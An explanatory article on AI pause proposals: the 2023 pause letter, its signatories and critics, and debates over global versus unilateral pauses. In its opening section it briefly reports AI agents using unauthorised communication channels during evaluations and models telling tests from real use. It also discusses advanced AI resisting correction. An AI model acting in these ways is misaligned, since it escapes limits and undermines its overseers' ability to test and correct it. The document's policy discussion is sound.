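# Support for an AI Pause Among People Worried About Existential Risk, and the Difference Between a Global and a Unilateral Pause

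## What a pause is, and who has to stop

An AI pause is a deliberate stop to some stage of frontier AI development, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the heads of some AI companies have proposed pauses or slowdowns. Many of them fear an existential risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its future. Most want a pause that binds every developer at once. People who share this fear disagree about whether one company or country should stop while the others carry on.

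### How developers build a frontier model

A pause has to apply to a particular stage of AI development, so the order of the stages matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data. They then run pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not adapted to any particular task.

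Post-training prepares the base model for use. Developers train it further on narrower data, such as a collection of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't, based on either people's preferences or a check with a definite answer, as in mathematics. They then connect the model to tools, filters and an interface, and deploy it internally for their own staff or externally for customers and the public. Some developers also publish the model's weights (the learned connection strengths), after which nobody can withdraw them.

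Capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, according to Bengio and colleagues. Stopping only pretraining would therefore allow much progress to continue. Stopping public release would still allow companies to use models internally, where outsiders know little about what the models do.

The fear of existential risk starts from how AI models are built. Developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it, and they still understand its inner workings poorly, so they cannot be sure that it has the goals they intended. A system more capable than people that had different goals would have reason to resist correction, and people might be unable to correct it. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February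 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also found that models more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes safety tests less informative. Their evidence predates December 2025. In July 2026, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had used unauthorised communication channels during cybersecurity evaluations.

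The speed of AI progress adds to the worry. If AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement), people may have little time to notice and fix what goes wrong. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies warned in an open letter of a real risk that capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wanted governments and industry to have the option of gaining more time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

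### Five choices

Two people who favour a pause may want different things. *Pause For Thought* (Scott Alexander, 2023) summarises a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. A call for a pause is definite only if it specifies who stops, which stage of AI development stops, how long the pause lasts, what starts or ends it, and who enforces it.

The main terms in the debate describe who stops. In a unilateral pause, one laboratory or country stops regardless of what its rivals do. In a coordinated pause, several developers or states stop together, by agreement or under a shared law. A global pause is a coordinated pause that covers every country able to build frontier AI. A pause among allied countries could be coordinated without being global. In Alexander's description of how that might work, the participating governments would ban models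 above some threshold, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export those chips to governments that stay out.

A unilateral pause can also be a first step towards a global one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for a worldwide moratorium, but suggests that the United States might find it easiest to halt its own industry first. It would then use its lead, the time a rival would need to match its present capability, to negotiate a halt with everyone else. The plan succeeds only if the pause becomes global, and that depends heavily on how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. The paper lists the size of this lead as an open question, along with whether American companies' foreign subsidiaries would undermine a domestic halt.

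The best-known demand for a pause covered only one stage of AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limit the letter of March 2023 to the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and exempt other research and products already on the market. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, proposed to measure size by the total computation in a training run. That measure is less useful now because so much of the improvement in models comes after pretraining. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) would have a laboratory stop all its frontier training runs and possibly its small-scale research on capabilities too. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, chose a narrower pause in November 2026, postponing the pretraining of its next flagship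 model but letting smaller internal research continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Proposed lengths range from Anthropic's six weeks, through the six months of the 2023 letter, to no fixed term. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums into those soon lifted, such as scientists' voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, and those that lawmakers turned into indefinite bans. The essay argues that campaigning for a pause in general terms makes an indefinite one more likely, and that an indefinite pause would probably do net harm. In the debate that Alexander summarised, most people thought six months was too short to stop anything, because companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway.

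A fixed date is the simplest way to end a pause, but many proposals use conditions instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports doing so. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue by Alexander, the supporter of a pause wants America and China to agree in advance on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would wind it down. Anthropic's delay had a date, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if security work had not progressed enough by January.

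A company can easily enforce its own pause by not starting a training run, but outsiders must take its word. Parties to an agreement need a way to verify that the others are keeping to it. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue proposes that America and China monitor each other's data centres. Business Standard reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an industry-wide standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Amodei wants binding federal law because he doubts that voluntary measures can secure wide compliance.

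| Proposal or act | Who stops | What stops | Until when | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | All laboratories able to train beyond GPT-4 | Training of models larger than GPT-4 | Six months | The laboratories, or governments if they fail to act |
| 2025 superintelligence statement (Future of Life Institute) | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
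| Mutual pause in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* | United States and China | Training of new models, while existing ones keep running | Agreed green lines | Both governments |
| Irving's proposal | One laboratory to begin with | Frontier training runs, perhaps smaller capability research | The laboratory resumes if others do not follow | The laboratory |
| Anthropic's delay (UA.News) | One laboratory | Pretraining of one model | At least six weeks | The laboratory |
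| 2026 employees' letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No term | Tools for a later slowdown, with US government support |

The proposal in the employees' letter is a form of what people in 2026 came to call pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping completely.

### Stopping alone, and promising to stop

A conditional commitment is a public promise to stop if named others stop too, or if a stated danger sign appears. Until the condition is met, whoever made the promise keeps building. People often mistake it for a unilateral pause, probably because one company or country can make the promise alone. Proposals for a mutual pause are also mistaken for unilateral ones, which is the joke of Alexander's dialogue. The supporter keeps proposing a bilateral, enforceable agreement with China, and the opponent keeps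 replying that America cannot stop alone.

Irving's plan is close to the boundary between a unilateral and a conditional pause. His laboratory stops first and starts again if no others follow, whereas a laboratory with a conditional commitment waits for the others. Both differ from an unconditional duty to stop, which Alexander calls "SURA", for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". On his definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Irving thinks that arguments against this version don't address the better versions. He also argues that a conditional promise is not necessarily easier for companies to make than a pause, because it commits them to act later on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour, which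 companies seldom do.

The worry about stopping alone is that the developers who care most about safety are the most likely to stop, so a unilateral pause may put the least careful developers in the lead. They would then build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps a little later, with fewer precautions.

### Before 2023

For years hardly anyone in the field had asked for a stop. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI systems reliable and getting them to do what people want. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it as a call to study robustness as well as capability. The letter did not call for a slowdown. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, counted over 70 early signatories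 from AI science and AI safety. They included all three founders of DeepMind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn of extinction from AI. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed. People who were building the technology and people who feared it could both sign because neither group had to give anything up.

Katja Grace, a researcher who had also signed, looked back on this reluctance at the end of 2022 in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She reported that people in her circle readily agreed not to speed AI up but dismissed any active attempt to slow it, though she allowed that she saw only one corner of a large community. She was bothered by a double standard about ambition, since the same people had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman machine, yet thought it delusional to try to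 coordinate a large number of human beings. By "slowing" she meant measures such as reducing funding for the whole field, shifting effort towards safer work, or halting certain systems until there was strong confidence in their safety.

She first argued that restraint is common, listing valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also doubted that economic pressure is as strong as people suppose, pointing out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939.

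The list does not fully support the conclusion, and Grace offered parts of it as guesses. A country that delays a vaccine does not usually fear that a rival's vaccine will threaten its independence. Nuclear weapons, also on her list, are an awkward example because several states had built them before any treaty restrained the rest. Human cloning and genetic modification are better examples. Grace pointed out that countries barely pursue them, even though doing so might give them a competitive edge and they have no explicit agreement to refrain. She also noted that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

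She also didn't think that coordination requires something like a world government. Nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, since almost nobody wants to. If advanced AI would probably kill its own builders, then good information might do much to stop people from building it, helped by stigma and by similar laws in different countries. For the same reason, she questioned whether AI development is an arms race, and used simple payoff models to argue that the case for racing weakens as the chance of shared destruction grows.

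Grace gave her opponents' best reply. If there is some hope of surviving, and the other side will build the AI regardless, it may matter enormously whose values win. She answered that safety research also helps the rival build safely, and that the rival's values might not turn out much worse than one's own. She did not claim to have settled the question. Supporters and critics of a unilateral pause still disagree over how much to fear the AI itself and how much to fear the people who might own it.

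Some of Grace's colleagues objected that campaigning for slower progress would betray their friends in the AI companies. She replied that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent, so people calling for caution would be siding with many of those friends. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

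Grace and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a delay is worth. In a passage she quotes, he predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace did not consider a year negligible, because safety research would continue, governments would change, and public opinion can move fast, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. She also suspected that regulation and public distaste often delay a technology for much longer than a year or two.

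Grace was less sure about when to slow down. Safety research may work better with more advanced systems to study, in which case a developer with a limited lead should slow down later rather than now. Fast progress now might also mean fewer sudden jumps. She knew of no decisive analysis of either point. She tentatively guessed that AI should be slowed, and was firm only that people who feared extinction had been wrong to rule it out with so little thought.

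## March to May 2023: the pause letter and its signatories

The first large attempt to slow AI down came about three months after Grace's essay. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and a little over a week later the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory, in an open letter, to stop training anything more powerful. Unlike the institute's 2015 letter, this one divided the people who feared extinction from AI, because signing it meant endorsing a particular pause.

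### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so that any system following the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, certify systems, assign liability for harm and fund safety research.

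The letter took part of its argument from OpenAI, which had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grew. The letter quoted this and replied that the point had come. Both statements concerned an agreement among developers, and the Future of Life Institute never asked one laboratory to stop while its rivals carried on. In its FAQ of 31 March, the institute said it thought the laboratories would themselves like a pause but felt pressure from competitors to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would ease that pressure.

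The letter therefore called for a coordinated pause, though it is less clear whether it called for a global one. Read literally, "all AI labs" includes Chinese laboratories. But the letter mentions no country and proposes no treaty, and a government moratorium would bind only the companies within that government's reach. The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This argument supports a pause that some countries don't join, but only if the pause is brief.

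The pause's short length was in some tension with the rest of the letter. The institute conceded in its FAQ that the governance measures would take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would help build the political will for them. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken literally, this principle would have extended the pause until they had that confidence, but the letter set no test for when training could resume.

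The letter's threshold was also vague, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4. A rival that wanted to comply could not have known exactly what the limit was, and the letter did not say who would check compliance.

### Who signed

The institute's staff wrote the letter and consulted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it.

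Besides Bengio and Russell, many people known for their concern about existential risk signed the letter. They included the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark; its executive director, Anthony Aguirre; Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, the institute and the Cambridge centre for existential risk; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed that centre; Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture; and the researchers Andrew Critch, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed.

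Some signatories disagreed with their own organisation or closest colleague about the letter. Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, all research scientists at DeepMind, signed the letter, which their chief executive rejected. Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed, although Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, refused.

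Much of the publicity came from signatories with no such history, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The most famous signatory, Elon Musk, had put money into AI safety years before and announced his own frontier laboratory, xAI, that July. Fortune (2023) also highlighted Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

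More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune reported it on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and the counter on its page had reached 31,810 by August 2026. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a figure of over 50,000 for the first two months, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's lower totals.

The early lists also contained false names. According to the institute, somebody shared the embargoed letter on social media, and people maliciously added others' names before the checks were ready. The institute then improved its procedure and vouched for the names at the top, but not for the thousands further down, so the total is at best a rough measure of interest.

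### Why Yudkowsky and Hinton refused

Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, as he explained in TIME the week the letter became news. He wrote that more than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the capabilities of 2023, and that making a superhuman system safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive the first failure of a superhuman system to learn from it. He thought a six-month pause was better than none but too short to make such a system safe.

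Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors used to train AI models, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If the policy began in the United States, China would have to see that the United States was trying to prevent a catastrophe and not seeking an advantage. Yudkowsky therefore accepted that one country might move first, provided the halt then became worldwide.

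Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement drew the most attention. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, the countries in it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear states to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Readers who shared Yudkowsky's worry argued over his plan on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objected that it makes sense for somebody who is 99 per cent sure of doom, as Yudkowsky seemed to be, but is reckless for anyone who puts the chance below 20 per cent, since bombing Chinese data centres could itself start a nuclear war. His defenders compared the threat of strikes to how states might enforce a ban on biological weapons, and expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first. The objection is strong against strikes on a nuclear power but much weaker against the rest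 of the plan, because a treaty that tracks chips and limits training could be worth having even if the chance of catastrophe is far lower.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May and said publicly that he feared what he had helped to build. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", which is nearly the letter's principle. But he told CNN, in an interview that KTVZ carried, that he had not signed the letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". Fortune (2023) also reported that in the same week he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", while placing himself among those who see an existential risk. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

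Hinton objected to an American pause, whereas the institute had asked everyone to pause. He might have replied that only those who chose to comply would pause, and his other remarks suggest this. According to MIT Sloan's summary, he thought a halt might be rational but that it was naive to expect one, partly because companies and countries compete. He doubted that coordination was possible, but that does not mean he thought it undesirable. Neither he nor the institute offered evidence about what Chinese developers would do if others stopped.

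### Why the heads of the laboratories refused

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 13 April. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he said that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Business Insider reported that he also agreed with parts of the letter's thrust, and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and the release, partly to study its safety.

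His complaint about nuance was partly fair, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell where the threshold lay, but he did not propose a better one.

In May Altman told the United States Senate that OpenAI had no plans to begin training GPT-5 within six months, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported. By his account, then, OpenAI would not train its next flagship model during the letter's six months. This was not a pause, because OpenAI promised nothing, nobody could verify it, and Google was meanwhile building Gemini, which The Decoder expected to be Google's most powerful system so far. But Altman's statement lends weight to the complaint that six months was too short to stop anything.

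Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, objected more fully in a later interview. He asked who would have stopped apart from the people who signed, and who would have monitored them. He said a pause was no use unless the whole world joined, including China. He also thought a pause could make things worse. During a ten-year moratorium, chips and data centres would keep improving, and when it ended an amateur at home might have the computing power that only a large company has now. This is known as compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Hassabis said there was some hope for the moment because the leading developers were few and knew one another.

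His example was a ten-year moratorium, but the letter asked for a pause of at least six months, during which much less hardware would accumulate. The overhang argument is stronger against the indefinite ban that Yudkowsky wanted, though his cap on computing power partly answered it. The remark about a few leaders who know one another could equally support a pause, because an agreement among them would get harder as more companies caught up. Hassabis's question about monitoring was better, and the institute had no detailed answer to it.

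Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the letter either. He gave his opinion of it in 2026, when he was calling for slower AI development himself.

### What signatories said about their reasons

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked some of the letter's signatories about their views to test whether everyone who signed feared extinction and expected a pause. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 people in total. Thirty-seven responded, 21 in interviews and the rest by questionnaire. They included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

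Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Some did want the pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it wise to give everybody a chance to breathe.

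Most had signed to get attention, hoping that regulators would act sooner and that the public would take the risks more seriously. Others wanted to help the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. Hinton and the signatories agreed that competition was an obstacle, but disagreed about whether a pause was still worth asking for.

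Struckman and Kupiec found that a large majority of their respondents did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Respondents worried about convincing misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Several complained that developers were releasing products they did not understand, which the roboticist Alan Winfield called "just bad engineering". A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nobody should build systems beyond GPT-4 if there was even a 1 per cent chance that they would wipe out humanity.

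Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and preferred to deal with present dangers. But he was also one of three respondents who suggested, with varying certainty, that governments regulate advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

The study cannot show what share of all signatories feared extinction. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, without peer review, and acknowledged that their sample was small and biased. About a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and they had deliberately oversampled people from MIT. Signatories could also have more than one worry. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, talked to them in April about political manipulation and careless engineering, and a month later signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Even so, the study is good evidence that the number of signatures does not measure how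 many people feared extinction or thought a pause would happen.

### Other objections and the replies

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of large language models, as evidence of AI's risks. The linguist Emily Bender, the AI-ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and their co-authors rejected the institute's use of their work. They objected that the letter focused on a hypothetical future of all-powerful machines and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar complaint that week.

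The institute replied that it also worried about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, weapons and environmental damage, and that people could work on both these and future risks. Its letter mentions propaganda and job losses before loss of control. But a pause addresses the distant danger better than the present ones, because halting training beyond GPT-4 does not help a worker whom an existing system has harmed. Gebru and her colleagues were partly wrong about the signatories' motives, however, since many of those whom Struckman and Kupiec reached had signed because of harms similar to those on Gebru's list.

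Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, argued against the letter together in an online discussion in April. Ng said better models could help in areas such as education and health care. He also thought a moratorium would hold only if governments enforced it, and that governments would set a bad precedent by halting a technology they did not understand. LeCun accepted government regulation of products but saw no point in slowing research.

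The institute had exempted other research and existing products from the pause, and Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had misunderstood the letter as a ban on AI research. Hospitals and schools could have gone on using GPT-4. The harm Ng described was therefore a delay to better models, which is real but smaller than the harm of losing the technology. The institute agreed with Ng that governments might have to step in to enforce a pause, but disagreed with him about whether they should.

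LeCun's distinction between research and products is reassuring only if the danger begins when a company releases a model. People who fear a loss of control think the danger could begin earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. LeCun was also confident that engineers would find a safe way to build advanced AI and then build it that way. Hassabis, who also opposed the pause, was unconvinced because nobody yet knew what the safe way was, and half the world might build it the wrong way even if LeCun got it right.

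Some critics expected the letter to achieve nothing. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, called the letter virtue signalling.

### No pause, and a statement that asked for none

They were right that the letter would not stop the laboratories, none of which paused in response. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop work on models more powerful than GPT-4, and blamed a "race to the bottom" that trapped company executives. Aguirre, in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), now spoke of "slowing down" AI and put his hopes in a summit on AI safety that Britain was organising for the autumn. He thought it "absolutely critical" that China, which the letter had not mentioned, take a leading part.

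The heads of the laboratories did sign a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May. Its single sentence of 22 words says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence, hoping it would draw wider agreement than a long letter could.

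About 350 people initially signed the new statement. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton, four of the best-known people who had refused to sign the pause letter but now endorsed the fear behind it. Bengio, Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark signed both texts. Fortune (2023) remarked on the irony that Altman had criticized the March letter for lacking nuance and then endorsed a 22-word statement. But the new text needed no threshold because it did not ask anyone to stop anything, so a laboratory head could sign it and still approve a larger training run.

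Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Some commentators suspected the signatories' companies of seeking publicity or favorable rules, and Gebru objected to warnings about extinction from people who had invested billions in the companies building the technology. Hassabis said he signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk at all. He did not claim to know how large the risk was, and he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI.

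## Autumn 2023 to 2024: the dispute over pausing without everyone

The people who signed the May statement agreed about the danger without agreeing that anyone should stop developing AI. That September, people who all took the danger seriously debated whether to pause in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists about thirty posts, mostly from September and October. Much of the debate was about a pause that some companies or countries would not join, because several participants doubted that a pause joined by everyone was achievable.

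According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause proposed in the March letter, although many participants had signed the letter. Most participants posted an essay and left. The main discussion took place in a long comment thread under an essay by Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause.

### What the participants wanted

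In his opening essay, the policy researcher David Manheim supported a moratorium but rejected a unilateral pause. He argued that if one company or country announced a halt, outsiders would have no good reason to believe it, the race would continue, and the least responsible developers would gain the most. He wanted governments to negotiate an international body that could ban dangerous kinds of models and relax each ban once safety experts agreed. In the meantime, he wanted every country to pass a law that, from 2025, would ban training any model larger than GPT-4 without that body's review. He did not say what the first countries to pass such a law should do if the rest never followed.

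Holly Elmore, who was leading protests at Meta's office in San Francisco, wanted an indefinite global moratorium, lasting until developers could show that it was safe to continue. She wanted companies to have to prove their systems safe, rather than the public having to prove them dangerous. She later told Alexander that he had relied too much on her opponents for his distinction between a "mere" pause and a regulatory one. She said most campaigners wanted a pause long enough for either regulation or alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to succeed. She added that the pause would at least keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible.

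Matthew Barnett doubted that campaigners could control how long a pause lasted. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end. One of his examples was Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which the government meant to last three months but which became part of a complete phase-out. Requiring companies to prove their systems safe could have the same effect, since nobody knew how to prove it. He also thought that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, because training would eventually become cheap enough for almost anyone to afford.

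Alexander thought the fear that a pause would lead to world dictatorship was silly. He argued that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that even voters who dislike AI would object once a ban restricted their own laptops. He was less sure that a pause would end on time, since California had more or less banned new housing without becoming a police state. An overlong pause worried him because he thought a future without AI was dangerous too. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century without AI at over 50 per cent. He still thought short, well-designed pauses were worth considering.

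Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed both a global and a partial pause. She thought a global pause was very unlikely, and feared that enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She argued that a partial pause would make catastrophe more likely in other ways. Since governments don't pause most new technologies, she put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to pause AI. A reader of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, a later repost, answered that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so the burden shifts once one accepts that AI does carry such a risk. This seems right, but it doesn't address Belrose's main claim that pausing would increase the risk.

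In a follow-up post that *Pause For Thought* quotes, Manheim said Belrose had convinced him that nearly all the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. He thought most of those who expected it to go badly would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

### Karnofsky's two answers

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave different answers for a global and a partial pause. His late October post, *We're Not Ready* (2023), first discloses that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if companies soon built AI capable of this using roughly their existing approach.

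If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause immediately, and governments would enforce it. The pause would cover general improvements to AI capabilities, the manufacture of more chips for large training runs, and algorithmic research that could contribute significantly to those improvements. It would end when scientists could see how to go a little further at negligible risk, and resume before the next step. This cycle might reasonably go on for decades.

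He had not thought so a few years earlier. By 2023, existing models were good enough for safety researchers to learn a great deal from them, and he found it hard to rule out that a modestly larger model would be dangerous. Even a model that seemed safe might become dangerous later, if someone stole its weights and others found ways to improve it.

But Karnofsky was not confident that campaigning for this pause would produce it. Some countries might pause, and researchers might move to countries that hadn't. Governments might ban large training runs but not work on chips, algorithms and post-training, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Weak rules might rely on voluntary compliance, in which case the people most worried about AI would stop while the least worried continued. Or governments might regulate the wrong thing, such as the release of models instead of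 their training.

He then assessed two hypothetical American pauses. In the first, Congress banned training runs larger than those of the best existing models until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risks, and the public broadly supported the ban. He thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, no sign of enforcement abroad and no limit on chips, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat. He thought the second would be bad, because a president imposed it by executive order, enforcement was patchy, and the next administration was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but they suggest that he cared less about whether every country joined at the start than about whether the pause would last long enough for others to follow.

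For the time being, he backed responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop under stated conditions. He saw them as a compromise that people less worried than he was could accept. One reader wondered whether his financial interests explained this preference. They may have had some influence, but he said he would choose a global pause, which would have halted both companies.

### Who gains when only some stop

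When only some developers pause, the careful ones lose ground to the rest, which Alexander called "burning timeline in a race". If the United States stops for six months and China does not, Chinese developers gain six months on American ones. The same happens between companies in one country when compliance is voluntary.

A leader can avoid this by pausing for less time than its lead. If a rival is two years behind, the leader can in principle spend almost two years on safety and still finish first. Alexander called this a surgical pause, and noted that a single leading laboratory could carry it out without anyone's agreement. But the laboratory must know both how far ahead it is and when it is close to building something dangerous. Supporters proposed being very conservative about both, which in practice means a shorter pause.

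Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a more radical reply. He thought it made almost no difference who finished first. A careful company might avoid destroying the world with its own system, but it could not safely use that system to stop everyone else from building one, so it would do no more good than if it had closed down. If he was right, a careful company loses very little by falling behind. But if a careful developer has a good chance of building safely and a careless one has a poor chance, falling behind greatly increases the danger. Manheim had this kind of prediction in mind.

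People can also make this objection without thinking that Chinese developers have worse values. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, told Alexander that he mainly wanted the leading laboratories to be few and on friendly terms, so that they could coordinate near the end. A pause that let a new group catch up would increase the number of laboratories that had to agree.

AI work may also move to countries that don't pause. Belrose expected illegal labs in pausing countries to train models on hardware rented abroad, and the least cautious researchers to take jobs, perhaps remotely, with companies in countries outside the agreement. The governments of those outside countries would invest in AI to get ahead while they could. Barnett compared such countries to tax havens, which survive many international attempts to close them because they gain so much from the capital they attract. He expected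 the gains from AI to be far larger.

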